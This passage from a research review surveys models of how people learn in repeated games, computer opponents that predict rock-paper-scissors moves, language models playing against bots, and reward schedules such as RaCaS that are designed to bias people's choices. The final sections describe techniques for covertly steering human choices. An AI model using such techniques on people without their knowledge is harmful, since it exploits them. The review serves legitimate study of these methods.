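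Chmura and colleagues also compared each model with three simple benchmarks: predicting that people would repeat their last choice, treating the two actions as equally likely, and using the overall frequency of each action. Only self-tuning EWA and impulse-matching learning predicted individuals' choices better than the overall frequencies did. Two other models did worse than treating the actions as equally likely. A model that sounds psychologically plausible can therefore be useless for prediction, and beating chance doesn't show that a model has captured any learning.

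### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Some learning rules can't be told apart in certain games. In matching pennies, suppose one player uses weighted fictitious play (δ = 1) and counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, while another uses reinforcement learning (δ = 0) and counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1. When the opponent shows heads, the first player adds 1 point to heads. The second adds 1 point to heads if they played heads and won, or subtracts 1 point from tails if they played tails and lost. Either way, heads gains 1 point relative to tails. The softmax rule depends only on the difference between the two scores, so both learning rules predict the same choice probabilities.

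If the other parameters and the starting values are the same, the two players will choose heads with the same probability in every round, even though one responds to missed payoffs and the other doesn't. Camerer and colleagues count a loss as 0, which avoids the problem but is an assumption about how people experience losses.

In most games, the learning rules overlap only partly, but they can still be hard to tell apart. In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) simulated players who followed known rules and tested whether four statistical methods could identify the rule behind the data. All four had difficulty. Salmon's later paper, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, concludes that the usual tests have little power to reject a wrong model. It also reports a new experiment, which suggests that people change their learning rule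 as they play.

In *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, James and Reagle investigate why some parameters are hard to estimate. They simulate EWA players in bidding problems and measure how much each parameter affects the players' attraction to different bids. If a parameter barely affects a player's choices, no method can estimate it well from them.

Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, also shows that fitting one set of parameters to people who learn differently can severely bias the results in favour of reinforcement learning over belief learning. The bias affects both how well the two models appear to fit and the estimated importance of each kind of learning in a combined model such as EWA.

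An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose Ann shows heads with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.2 in every round, so neither learns anything. Each plays ten rounds of matching pennies against an opponent who randomises evenly. Ann shows heads eight times and Ben shows it twice, and each wins half the time with either side. Ann has then won four times with heads and once with tails, and Ben the reverse. Erev and Roth's basic rule therefore predicts that Ann will show heads 80% of the time and Ben 20%, which is exactly right. Fictitious play uses only the opponent's moves, which have been about the same for both, so it predicts about 50% for each.

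Reinforcement learning fits better in this comparison because a person's past winnings indicate which action they prefer. It would also fit better on held-out players, since it would pick up their habits in the same way, so this usual protection against overfitting doesn't remove the bias. Mistaking habit for learning does no harm to an opponent who only wants to predict the next move. But an opponent who tried to steer Ann by rewarding tails would have no effect on her.

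Camerer and colleagues reply to some of these objections. They penalise EWA for its extra parameters, and they cite simulation studies, including Salmon's, as evidence that estimating EWA can generally show when a simpler rule produced the data, at least in many games and with reasonable sample sizes. Salmon interpreted the results of that study less favourably. Camerer and colleagues also accept Wilcox's earlier finding that differences between people lower the estimate of δ in games with mixed equilibria, and say this may explain why low values often fit well there. Self-tuning EWA also allows some variation between players, because its parameters depend on each player's experience.

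These replies support EWA more strongly as a predictor than as a description of how people think. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) left most of this literature out of their survey, *Learning and Equilibrium*, citing the findings of Salmon and Wilcox as well as a lack of space.

### Letting the models play against people

Shachat and Swarthout tested learning models by having them play games against people. If a model captures how people learn, playing against it should be like playing against another person. They used two games, each with two actions per player. In one, a game of pursuit and evasion, both players should go left two-thirds of the time. In the other, each player chose between a safe payoff of 1 and a gamble that paid 2 or nothing, depending on the other player's move.

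They first estimated the models from people playing each other, with 20 pairs in the pursuit game and 15 in the gambling game, for 100 or 200 rounds. They then recruited new participants, who played another person for 23 rounds. After that, without telling them, the software split each pair and had both people play against a program. The program followed either Erev and Roth's reinforcement model or EWA. (EWA played only the pursuit game. In the gambling game, some people chose the safe action so persistently that the model gave their behaviour a probability close to zero, and the estimation broke down.)

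The programs were better than people at detecting when an opponent favoured one action. In four of the six combinations of game, role and program, the program shifted further toward the best reply the more its human opponent departed from equilibrium, and in most of those four the relationship was nearly linear. There was generally no such relationship when people played each other.

But the programs' responses were too weak to be profitable. Even against one person who chose the safe action in every round, the program made the best reply only about 70% of the time. The programs never earned significantly more than people in the same role, and in two of the six combinations they earned significantly less.

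People seem to do roughly the opposite. In an earlier experiment with the pursuit game, Shachat and Swarthout had people play against a program that went left with a fixed probability. People began to take advantage of the program only when this probability was more than 15% away from the equilibrium value of two-thirds. Once they noticed, they changed their play sharply, and many ended up making the best reply every time.

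Average results can hide sudden changes in how individuals play. In a 1962 experiment by Lieberman, which Shachat and Swarthout review, the experimenter secretly switched to an exploitable strategy halfway through 200 rounds. The share of best replies rose gradually from about 20% to about 70% by the end. Everyone could have learned slowly, or people could have switched suddenly at different times. If they switched suddenly, a model fitted to the average would underestimate how abruptly a particular person might start exploiting an opponent.

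People's stated beliefs also suggest abrupt changes. Nyarko and Schotter, in *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, asked players to forecast their opponent's next move in each of 60 rounds and paid them for accuracy. Shachat and Swarthout report that these forecasts changed sharply from one round to the next, and that a model using the stated beliefs fitted people's choices better than reinforcement learning or EWA. Standard models infer beliefs from the opponent's past moves, so the inferred beliefs change much more smoothly.

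### Players who expect the opponent to learn

Unlike the rules so far, the influence model in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, by Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, describes a player who realises that the opponent is learning too. The player forecasts the opponent's next move from past moves, as in fictitious play, then adjusts the forecast for how the opponent will react to the player's own last move. In matching pennies, a matcher who has just shown heads would expect the opponent to lean toward tails next, and would therefore lean toward tails too.

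Griessinger and colleagues designed a competitive two-player game in which going for the biggest reward is a mistake for one player. At equilibrium both players earn the same. The first player should choose the action with their highest possible payoff most often, but the second should choose theirs (100 points) only a third of the time.

Sixty-four students in Lyon played 100 rounds against each of two opponents. Students in the second role chose the tempting action 48% of the time against their first opponent and 45% against the second. Only 15% of them outscored their opponents.

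Griessinger and colleagues then fitted three models to each person's choices. The influence model fitted most people best, but a simpler model was best for nearly a third. Plain reinforcement learning was best for fewer than 10%. Neither EWA nor a form of fictitious play that uses patterns over two rounds fitted better than the influence model. Second players whose choices fitted the influence model better were closer to equilibrium, lost by smaller margins and switched actions more often.

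This contrasts with the pooled estimates that place many games of this type close to reinforcement learning. Each person in the Lyon study had their own parameters, so pooling can't explain its result, which gives some support to Wilcox's argument. But the game was also different, and Salmon's doubts about choosing between similar rules still apply. A person whose choices fit the influence model best doesn't necessarily reason about the opponent's learning.

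In a second experiment, 76 students in Trento knowingly played the same game against programs. One program used fictitious play and the other used the more sophisticated influence model, with parameters taken from the average estimates in Lyon. The students varied in sophistication about as much as those in Lyon. In the first role, they earned more against fictitious play than against the influence model, but in the second role the program made no difference to their earnings. How well people exploit a predictable opponent therefore depends on their role in the game as well as on how they learn.

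### Letting a computer find the rule

Researchers wrote all these models by hand, so people may follow a rule that nobody has thought of. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, used an algorithm from physics and engineering to look for such a rule. The algorithm starts with a list of possible terms, such as the last reward or the square of the last expectation, and finds a short equation that fits the data.

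Participants inspected 100 phones from a factory, one at a time. After learning whether each phone worked, they estimated the probability that the next one would. The true probability drifted over time. For the 455 people in the first study, the algorithm found this rule, where Q is the person's last estimate and r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one:

change in Q = 0.11r − 0.24Q²

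The standard update, α(r − Q), always raises the estimate after a success. Under the new rule, this depends on how high the estimate already is:

| Last estimate | Change after a working phone | Change after a defective phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

Above about 0.68, even good news lowers the estimate. People in the study did lower high estimates after seeing a working phone. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since the answer after an unusually high one is likely to be lower whatever happens in between.

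The equation explained 20% of the variation in the first study, compared with 14% for the standard update. In a second study of 177 people, where the true probability changed faster, the algorithm found an equation of the same form, which explained 20% of the variation, compared with 17% for the standard update. The gain is modest, and most of the variation remains unexplained. When LaFollette and colleagues put the new rule into existing models of more complicated tasks, including a two-option bandit task, it improved predictions in eight of nine published data sets.

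In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2025), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues used neural networks to find out which part of the standard model is wrong. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people in a bandit task, where a person chose one of four options on each trial and received between 1 and 100 points. Each block had 150 trials, and the value of every option drifted over time.

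They trained three kinds of model on 80% of the people and tested them on a separate 10%:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best reinforcement-learning model, with six parameters | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with neural networks in place of its formulas | 60.8% |
| Recurrent neural network, free to remember anything about past trials | 68.3% |

The best reinforcement-learning model includes forgetting and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. In the second model, a network can learn any formula for an option's new value that uses only the latest reward and the option's previous value. This freedom made no significant difference. The network learned a nearly linear rule, although it could have learned a curved one like the one LaFollette and colleagues found. The tasks differ in several ways, which may explain the disagreement. LaFollette and colleagues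 asked people to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event, while the network was trained on choices between options worth varying numbers of points.

So in the four-option task, a better formula for updating values wouldn't close the gap. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that a successful model needs several flexible memory variables that can hold a richer record of the past. A single value loses much of that record. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 50, an option that pays 90 and then 10 ends up with a value of 40, and so does one that pays 30 and then 40. A standard model can't distinguish the two histories, but a person may remember the 90 and go back for it.

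## Computer opponents that predict moves in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies

Engineers first built machines to outguess people in the 1950s. At Bell Labs, David Hagelbarger made one that played matching pennies against his colleagues, and Claude Shannon made a simpler one. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the player had won each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice between them. It stored what the player had done the last two times each situation came up. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random. Both machines won more than half their rounds against people. Later programs mostly use the same idea with more memory.

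### Habits that give players away

Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random repeats their last move a third of the time and switches two-thirds of the time, whether they have just won or lost. So a player has a win-stay habit only if they repeat more than a third of their winning moves, and a lose-shift habit only if they switch after more than two-thirds of their losses.

Studies disagree about how common these habits are. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022) reports that earlier research on three-move games often found more lose-shift than win-stay. In a brain-imaging study of 46 people, *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, players tended to switch after a win, repeating the winning move only 26% of the time. The experimenters had set the number of wins, losses and draws in advance, so no habit could affect the players' results.

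Sundvall and Dyson's own players showed neither habit as a group. Forty people played blocks of 90 rounds against a computer that used each move equally often in random order. Many individuals did have habits, but these pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out. The table shows how many people had each one in the blocks with low points at stake:

| | After a win | After a loss | After a draw |
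|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats too often | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Favours one kind of switch | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| No detectable habit | 21 | 21 | 29 |

These counts probably miss milder habits, because the test could detect a habit only if a player responded the same way on about 16 of the roughly 30 times each outcome came up in a block. In *Rock-paper-scissors play*, Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021) also found that pairs of people played near-randomly overall, with individuals cycling through the moves in different ways.

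Studies find more consistently that people switch moves too often. People who try to be random tend to avoid long runs of the same move. In the imaging study, players repeated their last move 27% of the time overall. If a player does this and splits the other 73% evenly between the other two moves, an opponent can profit by always playing the move that the player's last move beats. After rock, for example, the opponent plays scissors, which beats paper 36% of the time and loses to rock 27% of the time. As long as the player doesn't notice, the opponent gains 9 rounds in every 100.

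The bias toward rock is smaller and less certain. In an experiment at Zhejiang University, 52 students chose rock in 35.5% of rounds, paper in 32.1% and scissors in 32.4%. In a game of 300 rounds, always playing paper against them would win about 9 more rounds than it lost. Sundvall and Dyson found almost the same share of rock, 35.3%, but the bias was statistically significant in only some of their analyses.

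The lean may depend on what the opponent has just done. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016) found that players tended to stay with rock after winning, to move from paper to rock after losing, and to move from scissors to rock after drawing. In all three cases the computer had just played scissors, so a program could anticipate all three tendencies by expecting rock after it plays scissors.

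### Testing for a pattern before betting on it

A predictor has to distinguish a player's habits from patterns that arise by chance. Researchers studying rhesus monkeys playing matching pennies used a computer opponent that does this with statistical tests. Harré (2018), in *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, describes two versions. In both, the monkey chooses left or right and gets a reward if the computer chooses the same side.

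Before each round, the version called algorithm 1 goes through these steps:

1. Calculate how often the monkey has gone left overall, and how often it has done so after the same last choice, the same last two choices, and so on up to four.
2. Test whether each of these five frequencies differs from one half by more than chance would explain.
3. If none does, pick a side at random with equal probability.
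4. Otherwise, take the significant frequency that is furthest from one half, and lean toward the side that the monkey is less likely to choose.

Suppose a monkey has gone left on 6 of the 8 occasions after choosing left twice. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time, so the computer ignores the pattern. If the monkey has gone left on 30 of 40 such occasions, the proportion is the same, but coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2 times in 1,000. The computer then chooses right more often.

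Algorithm 2 adds four tests that take into account which recent choices earned a reward. For example, a monkey might go left after every reward and right after every failure. As long as the computer chooses at random, the rewards are random, so the monkey's choices look random too. Algorithm 1 would find no pattern in them, while algorithm 2 would soon predict every choice.

Three monkeys played between 28,000 and 70,000 rounds against each version. Harré measured how strongly a monkey's next choice depended on the last round. Against algorithm 1, this dependence increased over time in all three monkeys. In one of them it came close to the maximum, so the last round almost determined the next choice. Against algorithm 2, it decreased. The monkeys apparently dropped patterns that lost them rewards and kept, or even strengthened, patterns that the computer couldn't detect.

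In *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation Predict Choice Behavior During a Mixed-Strategy Game* (2022), Parr, Calancie and colleagues had 27 teenage girls with borderline personality disorder and 27 without it play 600 rounds against an opponent based on algorithm 2. The girls chose a red or green target by looking at it. Those with the disorder showed slightly weaker reinforcement habits, particularly lose-shift, and the most impulsive of them won more often than the other players. This fits the idea that responding weakly or erratically to results protects a player, but the study was small and exploratory.

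### Markov models with several memory lengths

A Markov model predicts a player's next move using only their last few moves. A model with a memory of two, for example, finds every earlier time the player made the same two moves in the same order and counts what they did next.

Suppose a player's first ten moves are rock, rock, paper, scissors, rock, rock, paper, scissors, rock, rock. A program now has to choose its move for round 11:

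| Memory | Recent moves to look up | What followed them before | Prediction | Program plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | Rock | Rock three times, paper twice | Rock | Paper |
| Two moves | Rock, rock | Paper twice | Paper | Scissors |

The player is repeating a four-move pattern and plays paper next. The model with the longer memory wins, while the one with the shorter memory only draws, because rock is sometimes followed by rock and sometimes by paper, depending on what came before it.

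A longer memory isn't always better, though. With a memory of one there are only 3 possible histories, but there are 9 with a memory of two, 243 with five and 59,049 with ten. In a game of 300 rounds, a model with a long memory will usually have at most one earlier example of the current history to predict from.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, combined models with different memory lengths. In every round, each model picks a move, and the program records whether that move would have won. It then uses whichever model has done best over a set number of recent rounds, called the focus length. In one of their examples, the model with a one-move memory has the better score over the whole game but has gained nothing in the last five rounds, while the model with a four-move memory has gained 3. With a focus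 length of five, the program switches to the four-move model. A short focus length lets the program follow a player who changes habits, but makes it more likely to switch because of luck.

The 52 Zhejiang students each played 300 rounds against this program. It used memories of one to five moves and a focus length of five against 41 of them, and memories of one to ten moves and a focus length of ten against the other 11. Wang, Huang and colleagues report that it beat more than 95% of the players. On average, it won about 37 more rounds than it lost against the first group and 36 more against the second. If a third of rounds were draws, that is roughly 118 wins and 82 losses. In its most one-sided game, it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47.

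The benefit of combining the models is less clear. For the 11 players in the second group, Wang, Huang and colleagues calculated how each model would have scored alone against the same moves. The four-move model would have finished 48 rounds ahead on average, compared with 36 for the combination. This comparison is a little unfair, because the players were responding to the combined program and might also have evaded the four-move model's predictions if they had faced it.

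Models with memories of two to six moves did best, and those with memories of eight and nine did worst. Wang, Huang and colleagues link this to the limits of human short-term memory. But long-memory models have very few matching histories to learn from, so they would do badly even against players who could remember more.

### Warning people about the predictor

Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021), in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation*, tested whether a warning makes people less predictable, as it should if predictability comes from carelessness. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to produce a random sequence of 200 moves, then played 200 rounds against a computer, then tried to produce another random sequence. They had half a second to make each move.

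In two groups, the computer searched the student's past moves and results for patterns and played against the strongest one. Wong and colleagues told one of these groups how the computer played and stressed that they would have to be as random as possible to win, but told the other group nothing. A third group, also told nothing, played a computer that mostly cycled through rock, paper and scissors. Everyone started with 100 points, gained a point for each win and lost one for each loss.

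| Group | Average final score | Players who beat the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting computer, no warning | 76 | 3 of 51 |
| Predicting computer, warning | 79 | 4 of 48 |
| Cycling computer | 140 | 31 of 42 |

The warning made no significant difference. The number of players who beat the computer slightly understates how well they played, because the computer also gained a point whenever a player responded late or pressed the wrong key. At the error rates in the study, even a perfectly random player would have beaten the computer only about 40% of the time. But the average player lost over 20 points, which these errors can't explain.

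Wong and colleagues measured randomness by how much a file-compression method could shorten each sequence. The method reads the moves in order and replaces any stretch it has already seen with a single code. For example, it divides the sequence S P R P R P R P P S into S, P, R, PR, PRP, P and S, which turns ten moves into seven codes. They then divided the compressed length by the average for 1,000 computer-generated random sequences to get the normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity. A score near 1 means a sequence is about as hard to compress as a random one.

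Both groups' average scores fell within the range for random sequences during the game, but were lower before and after it. Wong and colleagues conclude that, by this measure, competition can make people as random as a computer's random-number generator.

Yet almost all of these apparently random players lost. One reason may be that compression measures patterns only in a player's own moves. Someone who always copies the last move of a randomly playing opponent produces a random sequence, but the opponent can predict every move. The computer in this experiment used results as well as moves, so it could find patterns of this kind, just as algorithm 2 could with the monkeys. Compression may also miss weak patterns in sequences as short as these, about 200 moves, that a predictor can still exploit.

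Two details weaken the finding about the warning. Before comparing the groups, Wong and colleagues removed 12 people whose sequences had unusually high or low complexity scores, 10 of whom had received no warning. If the warning mainly helped people who would otherwise have played very predictably, removing them would have hidden much of the effect. Many people without the warning also guessed what was happening. When asked whether the computer was predicting their moves, the unwarned group gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 7, compared with 4.7 in the warned group.

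### Which of their own patterns people can break

In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) gave each computer opponent, or bot, only one kind of pattern to look for. Each of 194 students played 300 rounds against one of eight bots. In the paper's terms, a player moves *up* by choosing the move that beats the last one (from rock to paper, for example), moves *down* by choosing the move that loses to it, or *stays* by repeating it.

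The simplest bots count how often the player has moved up, moved down or stayed, relative either to the player's own last move or to the bot's. They predict the most common of these and play the move that beats it. Other bots keep separate counts for different situations, such as after a win, loss or draw.

| Number of counts the bot keeps | Situation it takes into account | Result |
|---|---|---|
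| 3 | None | People beat both bots |
| 9 | One earlier move, or the last result | People beat one bot and were about even with two |
| 27 | A combination of two earlier moves or results | All three bots beat people |

Against the two most successful bots, only 4 of 20 and 4 of 26 players finished level or ahead.

People won significantly more rounds than they lost against the simplest bots, so they must have been predicting the bots, not just avoiding their predictions. Suppose a player has mostly moved up and has just played rock. The bot predicts paper and plays scissors, so the player can win by staying with rock. This works until staying becomes the most common response in the bot's records. The bot then predicts rock again and plays paper, and the player can start moving down to scissors. A bot that adds up a whole game's history changes its predictions slowly, like a fictitious player,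 so anyone who understands its rule can keep anticipating its moves.

The University of Alberta studies give a similar result for an even simpler predictor. In *A micro-genesis account of longer-form reinforcement learning in structured and unstructured environments*, Dyson and Asad (2021) analysed ten experiments with three kinds of computer opponent. *Unexploitable* opponents played each move equally often in random order, *exploitable* ones favoured a particular move, and *exploiting* ones tried to exploit any move the player favoured. People won 33.0% of rounds against unexploitable opponents that they met on their own, 43.8% against exploitable ones and 34.2% against exploiting ones. The exploiting computer therefore gained no advantage by watching for a favourite move.

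Brockbank and Vul had also used earlier games between pairs of people to calculate how far ahead an opponent would finish by exploiting each pattern perfectly. These estimates put the eight bots in almost exactly the right order (the correlation was 0.96), but they were much too high. The estimates ranged from roughly 40 to 90 rounds ahead after 300 rounds, whereas the actual results ranged from about 50 behind to 50 ahead. Recorded games show which habits people have, but not how they will respond to an opponent who exploits them.

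### Which patterns people find in an opponent

A later article by the same researchers, *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), adds an experiment in which each bot followed a fixed rule that people had to discover. Each of the seven bots followed its rule 90% of the time, so a player who knew the rule could win about 90% of rounds.

People won 59% to 67% of rounds against the four bots with the simplest rules, such as always moving up from the bot's own last move or copying the player's last move. They won only about 40% against two bots whose moves depended on the last result. One of these repeated its move after a win, moved up after a loss and moved down after a draw. People began to beat these two bots only in the last 100 rounds, and mainly after draws, so they seem to have learned one part of each rule. They won 34% of rounds, about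 chance level, against the most complex bot, whose moves also depended on its own previous switch.

People therefore have trouble spotting win-stay-lose-shift in an opponent, even though many play that way to some extent. They have similar limits when looking for an opponent's patterns and when trying to break their own patterns.

Sundvall and Dyson tested whether people could learn a winning rule that went against reinforcement. In 70% of rounds, their exploitable computer played the move that its last move would have beaten, and otherwise it chose at random. To beat it, a player had to repeat after a draw but switch after a win, the opposite of win-stay. People still won 49% of rounds, compared with about 80% for the best possible play. They made the right reply most often after a win, so people can evidently drop the win-stay habit when it clearly makes them lose.

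### Opponents that learn, and language models as players

Counting bots look only for the patterns that their designers chose. Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, instead used a small learning program with three perceptrons (very simple neural networks), one for each move. The perceptrons predicted the player's next move from both sides' last two moves, and the program adjusted them after every round.

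Of 1,370 online volunteers, 298 finished 300 rounds and passed the researchers' tests for paying attention. On average, they won 15 fewer rounds than they lost. The standard deviation was 28, twice what luck alone would produce among equally good players, so some people were much harder to predict than others.

Averaged over the whole game, people's responses to wins, losses and draws were close to random. Arai and colleagues checked shorter stretches for 54 simple rules, such as "after a win, move up". Many players followed a rule almost every time for a while, then abruptly dropped it. They tended to make these changes just as their results began to recover, presumably because what the program had learned no longer applied. Simulated players who chose at random showed such stretches only about as often as expected by chance.

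If this is right, people avoid exploitation partly by changing habits faster than the opponent can learn them. It would also explain why their choices can look random on average without being random. A better predictor would have to recognise a new habit within a few rounds, as the focus length in the Zhejiang program was meant to do.

Large language models are a more powerful kind of opponent, but so far researchers have compared them with people mostly by having both play the same bots. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 411 people who had played Brockbank and Vul's 15 bots. The researchers had four language models play 20 games of 300 rounds against each bot, with instructions based on those given to the people.

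Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often against the bots than people did, mainly because they found the bots' patterns sooner. They did clearly better than people against the two bots whose moves depended on the last result. No player did much better than chance against the most complex fixed bot. Against the two hardest predicting bots, people's win rate fell below a third, while these three models stayed slightly above a third. A smaller open model, GPT OSS 120B, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

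To find out why, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues searched for short programs that predicted each player's choices. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs. For every type of player, the resulting programs predicted choices better than an extended version of EWA.

The program for people keeps track of how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also take the opponent's previous move into account, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps a more detailed record. Except for the GPT OSS 120B program, which only learns which moves have worked well overall, all of them also learn which moves have worked well after each combination of the two players' last moves. This may be how people beat a cycling bot without explicitly forecasting its next move. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how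 players choose. The program for people describes an average, and some individuals probably keep track of more.

*Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* uses a language-model agent in place of human players. The agent proposes explanations of what a bot is doing and tests them as it plays, so researchers can study which step goes wrong when the agent fails to find a pattern.

Neither study had language models play against people. The ability to find a bot's fixed rule should help against a person with stable habits, but a person can change habits or start predicting the model. The results suggest that a general-purpose model could predict moves well without being designed for the game.

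### Prediction without steering

The predictors that beat people on average did so by fairly small margins:

| Opponent | Players | Predictor's wins minus losses, per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five Markov models (Wang, Huang and colleagues) | 41 | 12.5 |
| Ten Markov models (Wang, Huang and colleagues) | 11 | 11.9 |
| Pattern search, no warning (Wong and colleagues) | 51 | 12.1 |
| Pattern search, warning (Wong and colleagues) | 48 | 10.6 |
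| Perceptrons (Arai and colleagues) | 298 | 5.1 |

The differences between rows don't show which method is best, because the players, time limits and payments differed too. The figure for the perceptrons, for example, leaves out players the researchers judged inattentive.

Players had little reason to try harder. The Zhejiang students earned money for their points, and someone playing at random could expect 50 yuan in total. Losing by 37 rounds reduced this to about 44 yuan, a difference of less than one US dollar. Parr and colleagues told their players that they would be paid by results, at 10 cents a round, but gave everyone the same $30 gift card. Most of the other students received course credit or a fixed payment. People might play less predictably for higher stakes, or become more anxious and do worse.

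A predictor can beat chance only by exploiting a player's habits, so players could also have defended themselves completely by following a list of dice rolls. In many real situations, such as choosing what to buy or read, people can't protect themselves this way, because choosing at random would mean giving up what they want.

These programs choose whatever move seems most likely to win the current round, without accounting for how it will affect the player's later choices. They exploit people's patterns but aren't designed to steer them. Opponents can still change how people play. Dyson and Asad found that people playing the same unexploitable computer repeated moves more persistently in sessions that also included an exploitable opponent than in sessions that also included an exploiting one (40% versus 31% on their measure of repeating twice in a row). A program might therefore make someone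 more predictable by first letting them win with a repeated move, although none of these opponents was designed to do so.

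## Reward schedules designed to bias choices between equal options

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced the Choice Engineering Competition, a contest for algorithms designed, unlike the rock-paper-scissors programs, to steer people. Each participant chooses between two options 100 times and sees after each choice whether the chosen option gave a reward. A *reward schedule* sets the trials on which each option carries a reward. It can assign a reward to one option, both or neither on any trial, but each option must have exactly 25 rewards over the session. The schedule that gets people to choose a target option most often wins.

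The two options are equal only in their total number of rewards. Participants never see whether the option they didn't choose would have given a reward, so a reward on the non-target side has no effect when they choose the target. A schedule can therefore assign all 25 non-target rewards while the participant receives very few of them.

The competition had two tracks. In the static track, entrants set the rewards for all 100 trials in advance, and these were the same for every participant given that schedule. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ such schedules are possible. In the dynamic track, entrants wrote a program that set the rewards for each trial based on the participant's earlier choices and results.

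### Rules of thumb against models

Dan and Loewenstein asked whether quantitative models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. They call using rules of thumb *choice architecture* and using models *choice engineering*. An architect who believes that first impressions last might put all the target option's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end. An engineer would simulate a learner and search for the schedule that biases it most toward the target.

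They tried both approaches on a simulated reinforcement learner. Some of the engineered schedules assumed the correct model of this learner, and others assumed a different model of choice called CATIE.

| Schedule | Target choices by the simulated learner |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (target's rewards first, the others last) | 55% |
| Static, correct model | 64% |
| Dynamic, correct model | 70% |
| Static, wrong model | 53% |
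| Dynamic, wrong model | 52% |

Schedules engineered with the wrong model did worse than the rule of thumb, much as the assistive robots did harm when they assumed the wrong kind of learner. This is a serious risk with real people because the standard learning models leave so many of their choices unexplained. For the dynamic schedules, Dan and Loewenstein trained a neural network to place the rewards. Other researchers have since tested this approach on people, using a network trained on human choices.

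### How RaCaS places its rewards

The algorithm that biased people's choices most was based on rules of thumb. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) call it RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The Choice Engineering Competition let each person be first author of one entry per track, and the team submitted two static schedules and two slightly different versions of RaCaS.

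The team's first schedules were static. They put many of the target's rewards early and hid or delayed the other option's rewards. To hide a reward, the team placed it right after the target gave one, because people rarely switch immediately after a win. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers recalls that colleagues who tested these schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic. The team concluded that people might be drawn to the feeling of understanding a pattern as well as to the rewards, so it built the dynamic algorithm around an easy-to-find pattern.

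As long as the participant keeps choosing the target, it pays at regular intervals:

| Trials | Target pays on |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | every 2nd choice |
| 12–25 | every 3rd choice |
| 26–40 | every 4th choice |
| 41–60 | every 5th choice |
| 61–80 | every 4th choice |
| 81–100 | every 3rd choice |

A participant who keeps choosing the target from the start gets a reward on every second choice. By trial 10 they have five rewards, twice as many as the overall rate of one in four would give. The intervals between rewards then lengthen, and each change gives the participant a new pattern to work out. After trial 60 the intervals shorten again. If the program kept strictly to these intervals, a participant who always chose the target would collect all 25 target rewards by about trial 87.

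If the participant tries the other side, the pattern stops until the program detects that they have committed to the target again. The team intended this to punish exploring, but the participant loses only predictability and some time, since the unused rewards stay in the target's budget. If the participant chooses the target ten times in a row without a reward, the program returns to an easier version of the pattern.

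The non-target side must also have 25 rewards. RaCaS puts them on trials when the target is due to give a reward too. A person who has noticed that every fourth choice is rewarded is unlikely to try the other side on the fourth, so they get the reward they expected and don't see the other one. RaCaS puts any non-target rewards it hasn't hidden this way in the last trials of the session.

### What happened when people faced it

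The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. RaCaS set the rewards for 262 of them, and other entries set them for the remaining 3,259. Everyone received $0.40 plus one cent for each reward they found. To avoid wasting participants on weak entries, the organisers assigned more people to the schedules that were doing well.

Participants who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Its two versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%, a difference consistent with chance, and both did significantly better than every other entry. The bias grew during most of the session and varied widely between people. The standardised effect size of 1.16 implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so a fair number of participants probably showed little or no bias toward the target.

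Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this effect with a recent meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the meta-analysis estimated an average effect of only 0.04. But RaCaS controlled everything participants learned about the two options, whereas someone who changes the default on a form controls much less. The team also suggests that 69.8% is a lower bound on what their method could do, because they chose many of its settings arbitrarily. Better settings might well increase the bias in this task, but they wouldn't help much where people can share what they've learned or look up each option's rewards.

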